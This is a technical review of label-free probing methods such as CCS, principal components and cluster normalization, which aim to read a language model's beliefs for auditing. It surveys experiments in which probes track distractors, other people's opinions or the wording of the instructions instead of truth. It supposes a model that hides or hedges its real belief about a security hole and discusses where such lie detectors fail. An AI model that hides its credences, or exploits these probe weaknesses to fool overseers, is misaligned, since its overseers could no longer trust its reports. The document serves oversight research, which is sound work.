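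Training does sometimes find a consistent feature other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS probes on simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The losses were tiny, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers they examined, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. At one of these, the average output was 0.99 for the plain statements and 0.012 for the negated ones. This is Theorem 1 with an h that is 1 for every question. Subtracting the averages would largely prevent this in a linear probe, but the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, which let them use traces of the negation that the subtraction leaves behind. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the linear probes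 that most researchers use.

Many probes can reach a low loss, and the one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning whatever makes a method favour one solution over others that fit equally well. Farquhar and colleagues name the prompt, the training algorithm and the choice of model as possible sources, and know of no robust argument that any of them favours truth. The most prominent feature might be the model's knowledge, or it might be something else, as it often was when they planted irrelevant features in the questions. The good scores of CCS on some benchmarks therefore reflect those models and datasets, and the loss does not guarantee that CCS will do as well on questions nobody can check.

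### A precedent from image models

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to an earlier one about learning from unlabelled data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can guarantee a "disentangled" representation of arbitrary data without labels or helpful assumptions. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor behind the data, such as the size or brightness of an object in a picture, changes only one number in the representation.

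Independent factors can always be mixed into new factors that are also independent and have the same distribution. Suppose size s and brightness b are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Then (s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve, although each depends on both s and b. Either pair could have generated the same collection of pictures, so one cannot tell from the pictures alone which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues showed that suitable mixtures exist for other distributions too, including those where a simple rotation like this one would not work. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem holds even with infinitely many examples.

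Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers every unsupervised method, whereas Theorems 1 and 2 concern only the CCS loss, and another loss might use information that CCS ignores. Under both results, real data may still have structure that favours the right solution. Locatello and colleagues looked for evidence of this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not reliably identify the good models without labels. This is discouraging for CCS, because its users choose among random starts by picking the lowest loss.

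### Adding more rules of logic

CCS uses only one rule, that a claim and its negation have opposite truth values. Adding other rules of logic to the loss would eliminate some features other than truth. For example, "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true, and if A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. The word-count feature would fail the first of these rules because it gives "Yes" for the eight-word question "Are elephants mammals and is Paris in France?" but "No" for "Are elephants mammals?"

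But such rules only require answers to be consistent with each other. Whether elephants are mammals and whether Paris is in France are logically independent, so all four combinations of answers are consistent. Each combination determines, by the rules of logic, the answer to every compound question built from the two. The word-count probe's four answers can be extended to compound questions in the same way. The resulting feature would no longer be word count, but it would satisfy every rule and still classify the sun as cold.

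Levinstein and Herrmann make the general argument that coherence alone cannot identify truth. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

because the second expression is the negation of the first. If P means "commonly believed", then "true and commonly believed" satisfies the equation as well as "true" does. They add that checking all the axioms of probability would exclude some properties but come nowhere near isolating truth.

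Their equation does not quite describe what CCS measures. The probe receives two texts, x and its negation. If it applied "true and commonly believed" to each separately, it would give 0 to both whenever the true one was not commonly believed, and the consistency loss would penalize those scores. To avoid this, it would have to score the negated text by a different test, whether x is false or not commonly believed. That requires telling the two kinds of text apart, as the probe in Theorem 1 does.

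The share of people who believe a claim always obeys the rules of probability if each person is consistent. Suppose one person believes both A and B, another believes only A, and a third believes only B. Then 2/3 believe A, 2/3 believe B, and 1/3 believe "A and B". Everyone believes at least one of the two, and 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, as probability theory requires. Majority opinion can break these rules, since most people here accept A and most accept B, but most reject "A and B". A rule about conjunctions would therefore exclude a feature that records the majority's view, but not one that records the share of people who believe each claim. The second feature is a bigger problem for an auditor, because it is a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the same rules as a credence.

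Real people contradict themselves, so strict consistency checks might still count against this rival. But a model's own credences may also be incoherent, in which case the same checks would count against the feature the auditor wants.

### Listing the candidates

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, answered this kind of objection by arguing that a model may contain several truth-like features but probably only a few, so researchers could list them all and then identify the model's own belief. They could distinguish that belief from human opinion by using questions too hard for people. The feature for human opinion should be near 50/50 on these questions, while the feature for the model's belief should be confident if the model knows the answers.

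This test needs no labels, but it assumes that the model knows the answers. If the model is unsure whether a program has a security hole, its own belief is near 50/50, and the test would favor the feature for some overconfident commentator instead. An honestly unsure model would then appear to be hedging.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Information about what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps predict internet text, and language models can represent many features. Each of these sets of beliefs can satisfy the same rules as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect extra rules to remove trivial rivals but not these, though they call this speculation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives some support to the idea that models represent other people's beliefs, noting that models can adopt personas, such as a conspiracy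 theorist, that take very different claims to be true.

The evidence that CCS finds such beliefs is weaker than the theorems. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, probes appeared to report the opinion of a fictional character, but they acknowledge that the probes might only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. Burns also doubted that a model would work out a particular celebrity's view of a question unless the prompt called for it. Neither side has counted how many rival beliefs are active on an ordinary question.

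The length of the list may matter less than this dispute suggests. Ten well-chosen yes/no tests would be enough to pick one candidate out of a thousand. It is harder to find even one test that separates the model's belief from its representation of what another well-informed agent believes. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several candidate probes, weighting them either by their agreement with one another or by their performance on easy labelled questions, which occasionally helped. On a dataset of political claims, the output of one combination of principal components did not confuse political leaning with truth, but it showed the equivalent error on online comments. They did not test more sophisticated consistency rules, so how much those would help in practice is unknown.

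Testing how a model uses a feature might help where testing for logical consistency fails. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt a condition from a 2023 paper by Harding, that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses that pattern to accomplish its task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise proposes four criteria for belief and cautions against designing probes around only one of them. Use alone would not be enough either, because a model that predicts what a conspiracy theorist will write next uses its representation of that person's beliefs. The auditor would need to know which feature guides the model's own actions, such as its decision whether to run the suspect program.

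## Experiments with planted features, and attempted repairs

The two theorems show that a probe can follow an irrelevant feature and still have the lowest possible loss, but they don't show that training produces such probes. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does by planting distractors (features unrelated to the right answer) in ordinary datasets. Label-free probes often learned the distractor instead of the answer. Researchers have since tried several repairs. A repair that works only on distractors the investigator already knows about would be of limited use to an auditor, because real data doesn't come with a list of them.

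### Random words

The simplest experiment used IMDb film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each review appeared in two texts, one calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative", which formed a contrast pair. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

The experiment used CCS, trained from 50 random starts, the principal-component method, and k-means, which sorts the differences between paired texts into two clusters. Without the planted words, all three methods classified the reviews well. With the planted words, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%. The principal-component method and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by planted word, and a substantial number of the CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so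 the activations still contained the information about sentiment.

It is not obvious how CCS could learn the planted word. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that simply detected "Shed" would give them the same output, and the consistency loss would penalize it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the model also represents combinations of features along directions of their own, like the XORs in the LLaMA-2-13B experiments. Suppose the value along one direction is 1 when "positive" occurs with "Shed" or "negative" with "Banana", and −1 otherwise:

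| Planted word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text |
|---|---|---|
| Shed | 1 | −1 |
| Banana | −1 | 1 |

The two texts in each pair now have opposite values, as CCS requires. The "positive" texts and the "negative" texts each average zero, so subtracting each group's average changes nothing. A probe along this direction classifies every "Shed" review as positive and every "Banana" review as negative.

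The same two words had different effects on other datasets and models. In DBpedia, where the task is to choose between two possible topics for a short text, the right choice remained more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the planted word. The principal-component method and k-means still found the right choice, while CCS sometimes found it and sometimes found the word. With T5-11B, every label-free method was near chance on DBpedia, although a labelled probe could do the task. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, was more resistant to the planted words. Success therefore depended on how prominent the right answer was compared with the other features in the activations.

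### Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues also replaced "Banana" with a more natural distractor, another person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it gave Alice's opinion, positive or negative, which the researchers chose at random. The prompt then asked for the model's own view and ended in "positive" or "negative" as before.

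The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. This time nearly all the CCS runs gave the same result, and the problem appeared at every layer of Chinchilla that the researchers examined. T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similarly clear pattern only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only be detecting whether the "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text, rather than tracking her belief. Both kinds of probe would give the same outputs, because the words match in the "positive" text when Alice thinks the review is positive and in the "negative" text when she thinks it is negative. A prompt that conveyed her opinion differently, such as "Alice loved this film", would help to tell them apart. The probe fails to identify the review's sentiment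 in both cases, but word matching would not support the worry that probes pick up the beliefs of simulated people.

The model may also have believed Alice. The prompt describes her as an expert, and if her opinion changed the model's credence, a perfect credence probe would move toward her answers too. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on six smaller models, using a similar statement of opinion, and recorded the models' own answers. Phi-3 was right 93% of the time without the opinion and 92% with it, so the opinion hardly influenced its answers. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 68% to 59%. Persuasion may therefore account for part of the effect in some models. The opinion often distracted the probes in the six models too, though less than in Chinchilla.

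In a third experiment, Alice had a general attitude but did not comment on the text in question. Farquhar and colleagues used DBpedia again and began each prompt with three worked examples. Alice chose the right topic in one of them. In the other two, the right topic was "company", and she deliberately chose the wrong topic because she opposes capitalism. The final example ended with Alice's choice, which was "1" in one text of the pair and "2" in the other. Half of the test examples were about companies.

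In almost half of the CCS runs, the probe's answers about companies matched Alice's wrong ones. These probes did well on the other topics, so the errors were not simply a failure to learn the task. The principal-component method and k-means mostly stayed accurate on companies, although plots of the activations showed separate clusters for companies and other topics.

Word matching can't explain this result, because Alice had not yet given an answer. But the text presents the answer as something Alice says, and given the examples, it is true that she would choose the wrong topic. A probe that tracked whether the whole text was true could therefore agree with Alice's answer without tracking her belief instead of the model's own.

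Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the result on three smaller models. With Mistral-7B, none of the CCS runs produced a probe that tracked Alice's answers. The model's own output did follow her answers, and its accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt included her attitude. The principal-component method still classified every company example correctly, so the probe was right where the output was wrong, as an auditor would hope. Laurito and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's attitude more distinctly. If so, the problem would be worse in larger models, but one large model and three small ones are not enough to establish a trend.

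### What makes a distractor win

Canavan and colleagues compared distractors of different strengths using Llama 3.1 8B and mathematics problems from GSM8K, in a study that also covered unbalanced training data and unanswerable questions. Each prompt contained a correct and an incorrect solution, and the task was to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. The researchers marked one solution at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer. In another, the solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. In a third, it was in the past or future tense.

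The professor's agreement lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 with the change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement has a larger effect because it is more salient to the model. This is plausible, but they infer the salience from the size of the effect. Measuring how much the activations vary along each feature would test this independently. The professor's agreement is also the only one of the three features that would normally count as evidence, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect a real change in the model's credence.

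Distractors that were already in the data provide clearer evidence. The LIAR dataset contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with one label for factual accuracy and an uncorrelated one for political leaning. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, as they should, but nearly every method's answers still did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. This was true even of a probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers.

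The model may not have known whether many of the statements were accurate, because checking them can require specific facts that a small model lacks, while their political leaning is often clear from the wording. But this would explain only why the probes failed to find accuracy. If the model didn't know, a probe that tracked its credence should have given values near 0.5 instead of sorting the statements by political side.

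Canavan and colleagues found a similar pattern in comments on news articles. Some prompts asked whether a comment was toxic and others whether it was sexually explicit. Even when the question was about explicitness, almost every method's answers matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

In their summary of the work, the researchers also describe a task closer to the security-hole example, spotting malicious sequences of computer commands. Scores were low even when half of the training examples were malicious, and they attribute this partly to salient features such as answer length, a distractor nobody had planted. The safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that followed length would do little better than guessing.

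These results fit the account of CCS as a search for directions with high variance. On this account, CCS picks a distractor over truth only if the distractor takes opposite values on the two texts in a pair and varies more than truth does. How prominent truth is also depends on the layer and the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that factual truth becomes separate from sentence polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negative) only in a model's middle layers, while arithmetic truth keeps emerging through the late ones. Instructions to assess truth also changed the directions that the probes learned. A distractor that is harmless at one layer or with one prompt may therefore dominate at another layer or with another prompt.

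Changing the objective would probably not solve this. In the Banana and Shed example, the combination of planted word and answer takes exactly opposite values for the two members of every pair, so it would also meet the relative consistency standard that Schouten and Bloem propose.

### Normalizing similar pairs together

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractors before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalization, first averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. The average keeps what the texts share, such as the planted word, while the effects of "positive" and "negative" should largely cancel out, as should those of truth and falsehood. A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, without needing labels or a preset number of groups. Within each group, the method subtracts the average activations of the "positive" texts from those of each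 "positive" text, does the same for the "negative" texts, and rescales the activations.

In the example above, one group would contain the "Shed" reviews. Their "positive" texts all have the value 1 along the distracting direction, so subtracting the average leaves 0. Their "negative" texts likewise go from −1 to 0. This removes the distractor. The truth signal remains if the group contains similar numbers of positive and negative reviews, because the average effect of truth within the group is then close to zero.

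Laurito and colleagues obtained these accuracies on film reviews with Mistral-7B:

| Distractor | Method | Standard normalization (%) | Cluster normalization (%) | Labelled probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

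The method is useful to an auditor because it doesn't require knowing what the distractor is. But the distractor has to divide the pairs into groups that the algorithm can find. "Banana" and "Shed" divide them cleanly, whereas a feature that varies by degree, such as the popularity of a claim, may not. Canavan and colleagues tried the method on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer and found no appreciable improvement for either CCS or the principal-component method. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the method made the probes of one model, Phi-2, less accurate.

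Cluster normalization could also remove information about truth. Suppose one cluster consists of questions about popular misconceptions, such as the belief that a seahorse emoji exists, and the right answer is always "No". Every "Yes" text in the cluster is then false. If falsehood has the value −1, the average value of those texts is −1, and subtracting it leaves 0 for each. The probe can then no longer learn from the questions on which truth and popular opinion differ.

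A related risk is that the model works out the answer before it reaches the final "Yes" or "No". Both texts then contain that information, so their average does too, and the algorithm might group the questions by their right answers. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the average to contain no information about truth. They say this seems to hold in practice but may need further study.

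Cluster normalization also does not separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B about true and false claims, with and without an introduction describing a careful Professor Smith who avoids common myths. With standard normalization, CCS scored 66% without the professor and 76% with him. With cluster normalization, it scored 65% and 76%. A probe trained on labels scored 81% in both conditions. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the prompt had changed the quality of the knowledge feature itself, so there was no distractor to remove.

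### Combining many probes

Canavan and colleagues tried to outweigh distractors by adding up the scores of 128 or 256 candidate probes, which were either random directions or principal components.

One way to weight the candidates without labels is to add them to a total one at a time, reversing a candidate's sign if it disagrees with the current total on at least half of the training questions. This requires no knowledge of the distractor, but the result favours truth only if truth has enough influence on the candidates. If political leaning accounts for more of the variation in the activations, it will tend to influence random directions more as well, and combining the candidates will reinforce it.

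The other way uses easy questions with known answers, in this case the comparisons of numbers. A candidate that achieves an AUROC of A on them gets a weight proportional to

exp((A − 0.5) / 0.1)

A candidate with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. A direction that tracks only political leaning should score near 0.5 on number comparisons, so this weighting can suppress it even if nobody anticipated it. However, useless candidates can together outweigh a good one because there are so many of them. If one candidate scores 0.9 and the other 127 score 0.5, the good one gets 55/(55 + 127), or about 30%, of the total weight.

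Easy questions such as number comparisons also can't separate the model's credence from what experts or most people think, because everyone agrees on the answers. The investigator would need labelled questions on which these beliefs differ. To choose them, the investigator would first have to suspect which other belief the probe might be tracking.

Another variant trains a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary labelled loss on the easy ones. CCS is meant to find the prominent features in the task, and the labels are meant to exclude those that don't track truth.

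None of these combinations was reliable, and even the one that avoided political leaning on LIAR failed on the news comments. The researchers also tried scaling the candidates so that those with high variance would not dominate the total, but this reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer. The high-variance directions may also have carried information about which solution was correct, so reducing their influence would have weakened that information along with the distractor.

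### Comparing a statement with its opposite

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) train CCS in the usual way and then check whether its outputs are consistent across opposing statements. They say they aim to evaluate the probe, not improve it, so their polarity-aware CCS can at most warn an investigator that something is wrong.

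They pair a safe statement with a harmful one, for example "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Adding "Yes" and "No" to each gives four texts. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ its outputs for the harmful one. Accepting one statement should go with rejecting the other, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. Two measures test this:

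Polar consistency = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Contradiction index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Despite its name, polar consistency is best when it is close to zero. It is negative if the probe prefers the safe statement with one answer word and the harmful statement with the other. The contradiction index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first two rows below are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the other two apply their formulas to probes discussed earlier:

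| Probe | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Follows a planted word found in both statements | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives 0.5 for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The third row suggests that the contradiction index could expose a probe like the one that learned "Shed", even if nobody had noticed the word, as long as the word appeared in both statements. But the index would miss a probe that learned a distractor that reverses when the statement is negated. Political leaning often reverses this way, since the denial of a left-wing claim tends to be right-wing. Public opinion does too, because people who accept a claim usually reject its opposite.

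The last row is a problem for an auditor concerned with hedging, because honest uncertainty would score as more contradictory than a confident opinion. A probe that perfectly reported an unsure model's credence would get a contradiction index of 0.5. In the larger models, the median was 0.41 where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One dataset contained opposites formed by adding "not", and another also contained rephrased statements. In the larger models, the average difference between these two datasets was 0.030 for polar consistency and 0.073 for the contradiction index. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" produced much larger differences, of 0.274 and 0.322. They conclude that the measures respond to meaning, not just to wording.

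The word "not" appeared in roughly half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, so a probe could not have told them apart by that word alone. However, replacing "not" with "ttt" removes both a familiar word and its meaning, so a probe that relied on combinations of "not" with hostile words would also have produced different scores. The control therefore tests one suspected cue, which the investigator has to choose in advance. The statements also contrast harmful with safe rather than true with false, so even a consistent probe might be tracking social acceptability.

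### Removing the effect of the instructions

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, address a distractor that comes from how the question is phrased. A model that judges a proposed answer to be correct may have to express that judgment as "Yes", "True" or "A", or as "No" if the question is whether the answer is incorrect. Just before the model replies, its activations contain information about both the judgment and the word it is about to output, and a probe can confuse the two.

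Suppose a probe scores a proposed answer by adding two values: 1 if the model judges the answer correct or −1 if it judges it incorrect, and 2 if the model's next word is "Yes" or −2 if it is "No". Under the question "Is the proposed answer correct?", a correct answer scores 1 + 2 = 3 and an incorrect one −3. Under "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", a correct answer scores 1 − 2 = −1 and an incorrect one 1. The probe now ranks the incorrect answer higher, even though the model's judgment is the same. Removing the word's contribution leaves 1 for the correct answer and −1 for the incorrect one under both questions.

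To find what to remove, Jang and colleagues gave the model the same input with different instructions and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The judgment should mostly cancel out, leaving the effect of the instructions. Across many inputs, these differences were concentrated in a few directions, typically about eight, which they call the expression subspace. If w is the probe's direction and the columns of E are the directions to remove, the corrected probe is

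w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

where I leaves w unchanged and EEᵀw is the part of w that lies in the expression subspace.

The probe w in the main experiments was not label-free. Jang and colleagues computed it from the difference between average activations for correct and incorrect answers, as marked by the benchmarks. Only the expression subspace was found without those labels. The following AUROCs are averages over 14 combinations of model and dataset:

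| Instruction | Original probe | Corrected probe | Probe fitted to this instruction | Model's own reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.788 |
| Is the answer incorrect? | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Reply "No" if the answer is correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| Reply "False" if the answer is correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |

The correction recovered nearly all the accuracy lost under the negated question. The change was largest for Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions. The model handled the negated question well, with an AUROC of 0.853, but the original probe fell to 0.174, so it usually ranked incorrect answers above correct ones. The corrected probe reached 0.829. This fits the explanation above, because a probe that partly detects "Yes" will fail most on a model that reliably switches from "Yes" to "No".

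The investigator has to know roughly what kind of distractor to look for. When Jang and colleagues found the subspace using only changes of response format, such as "A" instead of "Yes", the AUROC under the negated question rose from 0.650 to 0.733. Adding pairs of ordinary and negated questions raised it to 0.802. These pairs came from other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a response is safe, so the investigator does not need examples of the exact question that causes trouble. The correction also generalized to instructions that reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No". But the correction removes only what changes with the instructions. The political leaning of a statement is the same under both versions of the question, so it cancels out in the subtraction and remains in the probe.

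Probing an earlier layer avoids much of this problem. Halfway through the models, the original probe scored 0.786 under the ordinary question and 0.783 under the negated one. At 90% of the depth, it scored 0.813 and 0.632 respectively. The probe could therefore read the judgment before the instructions began to interfere, which agrees with the 2022 finding that CCS held up better in UnifiedQA's encoder than in its decoder.

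Jang and colleagues also built a version of the probe that learns from the model's own "Yes" and "No" replies to the ordinary question instead of benchmark labels. Under the negated question, the uncorrected version predicted those earlier replies with a median AUROC of 0.354, and the corrected version with 0.925. Even when the model's replies to the two questions expressed opposite judgments, the corrected probe predicted the ordinary reply with an AUROC of 0.953, so the activations still preserved the first judgment.

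This version helps if a model is confused by the wording of a question, but it depends on the model's ordinary replies being sincere. If the model from the opening example denied that the program had a security hole while internally favouring "yes", its denial would become a training label, and the probe would learn to reproduce it.

An auditor might instead treat hedging as an effect of instructions, and compare activations on the same question when the prompt asks for caution and when it asks for a bold answer. The auditor would need some idea of what makes the model hedge. Subtracting the difference would also have to leave the credence intact, and it might not if a request for caution makes the model less sure. Jang and colleagues studied only two-way judgments, so their results don't show whether the method can separate a credence of 95% from a stated 50%.

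## Where labels enter label-free probes

Researchers train CCS probes without labels, but most still use labels for other steps, such as deciding which end of the probe means "true" or which layer to read. An auditor without labels can't check these choices, and should therefore expect lower accuracy than the published scores.

### Which end means "true"

The CCS loss does not determine which end of a probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate on each test set. Farquhar and colleagues and Wen and colleagues did the same, and Canavan and colleagues chose the reading with the higher AUROC. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a milder version for the principal-component method. It chooses the reading on the training questions, without using the test answers.

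Under the usual rule, no probe can score below 50%. If a coin-flip probe gets 46% of the test questions right, the researchers report 54%. On n questions, the average reported score for coin-flipping is about

0.5 + 0.4/√n

or 52% for 400 questions. The inflation can be much larger for a random direction in a model's activations, because its answers are not independent coin flips. Suppose sentiment accounts for much of the variation in the activations on film reviews. Half of all random directions might then classify 70% of the reviews correctly and the other half 30%. Their true average is 50%, but every one of them would be reported as 70%.

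If a probe is right 71% of the time when read correctly, 25 labelled questions are enough to identify which of its two outputs means "true" about 99% of the time. This helps on the hard questions only if the same output means "true" there. Burns and colleagues made this choice separately for each test set, so their transfer scores don't show whether the meaning stays the same.

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is unsure can ignore whether the probe is reversed. Reversing it turns 0.95 into 0.05 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the hedging model still looks confident. But a user who wants to know whether the program has a security hole needs to know which of the two readings is correct.

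### Settling it with "and"

Burns and colleagues suggest a way to decide which end of the probe means "true" without labels. It uses "and", which, unlike negation, does not treat true and false symmetrically. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "The sun is cold" at opposite ends. If the probe tracks truth, one of them is true and the other false, so "Paris is in France and the sun is cold" must be false. The end where the probe puts this compound is therefore the false end. Joining the statements with "or" produces a true statement, which provides a second check. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) reports using conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

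The fix works only if the probe can handle compound statements. *ccs on compound sentences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this with answers from TruthfulQA, either alone or joined in pairs. These are the accuracies of CCS probes trained on single answers, next to those of random probes:

| Test statements | Llama 2 70B, random (%) | Llama 2 70B, CCS (%) | Llama 3 70B, random (%) | Llama 3 70B, CCS (%) |
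|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 60.2 | 75.9 | 65.4 | 75.9 |
| Joined by "and" | 58.4 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| Joined by "or" | 56.4 | 63.8 | 55.1 | 61.0 |

If a probe is right on about 75% of single answers and of conjunctions, and its errors are unrelated, roughly two thirds of the conjunctions will point to the correct reading. A majority vote over a hundred of them would almost always pick that reading. However, the fix requires the same end of the probe to mean "true" for both single and compound statements. The random probes' scores suggest that the better reading was chosen separately for each kind of statement. If so, the table doesn't show that this requirement is met.

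Conjunctions also can't show that the probe tracks truth. If it tracked popular opinion instead, the procedure would only identify which end means "popular".

### The layer

The CCS scores that Wen and colleagues reported came from the best layer, and accuracy varied a good deal between layers. Choosing the best layer can raise the score by luck alone. If ten independent coin-flip probes answered 933 questions, the size of the Alpaca test set, and each was scored in whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, the top score would typically be about 53%. CCS scored 53.0% on Alpaca, so it may have done no better than chance there, although the comparison is rough because neighbouring layers are not independent. Its 67.0% on the 2,971 test questions of GSM8K is far too high to be chance.

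Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified GSM8K problems. An auditor could similarly choose a layer using a benchmark with known answers, then use it for the real task. This is risky because there is evidence that factual and arithmetic truth emerge at different depths.

Burns and colleagues did not use labels to choose where to probe in their main experiments. They read the last layer, and where a model had both an encoder and a decoder, they used whichever generally gave the lower loss. For UnifiedQA this was the encoder, the part that later withstood the misleading prefix. But the last layer is not always a safe default. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) added phrases such as "That's right!" after the answer. With GPT-J, this made CCS much less accurate at the last layer but did not affect a probe trained with labels.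 CCS lost less accuracy eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that models like GPT-J discard information near the output unless it helps predict the next word.

### The prompt

Farquhar and colleagues showed that the wording of the prompt can matter a lot even without a planted distractor. They gave Chinchilla questions and proposed answers from TruthfulQA and asked whether each answer was true or false. In a second version, they first told the model to interpret questions literally, research each answer carefully, avoid common myths and decline to comment unless certain. In a third, they presented these as instructions given to a Professor Smith.

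Accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with either preamble, especially for the principal-component method and k-means. The differences were less systematic in the other models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such irrelevant details.

The preambles are arguably relevant, because TruthfulQA marks answers on a literal reading and the instructions may encourage the model to actively evaluate truth, as CCS requires. But this doesn't help the auditor much. Someone who had tried only the plain prompt could not have known that mentioning a professor would improve the results.

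Burns and colleagues mostly avoided choosing a single wording by training on all their wordings of each question and averaging the results, and an auditor can do the same. But in an experiment on how few examples CCS needs, Burns and colleagues trained on the prompt for which the model's own answers were most accurate, and identifying that prompt requires labels.

### The random start

CCS can also give different results depending on where training starts. Schouten and Bloem tried 30 random starts on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. When they read the activations at the answer token, accuracy averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. On film reviews, accuracy averaged 87% and hardly varied between starts.

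Keeping the training run with the lowest loss needs no labels, but a probe with a low loss on the training questions can have a high loss on new ones. Roger found that CCS probes often overfitted, and that their loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a loss of 0.2, since 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.16 + 0.04. Burns replied that an unsupervised method doesn't need to separate training questions from test questions, because researchers can include the hard questions in the training data. Still, checking the loss on new questions would expose overfitting without using labels.

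Another check that needs no labels is to compare the directions CCS finds from different starts. Roger found that these directions were similar on datasets where CCS was accurate, so wide disagreement is a reason for suspicion. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because when Farquhar and colleagues included Alice's opinion in the text, nearly all of their 50 starts converged on that opinion.

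Even a stable result need not be unique. Roger trained 20 probes in sequence, each perpendicular to all the previous ones so that it had to use different information. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the sequence. Burns responded that these probes might sort statements in much the same way, in which case the choice between them would not matter. That may be true for yes-or-no answers, but an auditor measuring credence also needs the probes to agree on whether a particular answer deserves 0.6 or 0.95, and accuracy doesn't measure that agreement.

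### The mix of answers

Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires knowing the answers. Balance matters because, if the same answer is always right, subtracting the averages for the "Yes" and "No" texts also removes the truth signal. This could happen within a single group under cluster normalization.

A less extreme imbalance weakens the signal. If truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1, and a share q of the right answers is "Yes", the variance due to truth after the subtraction is

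4q(1 − q)

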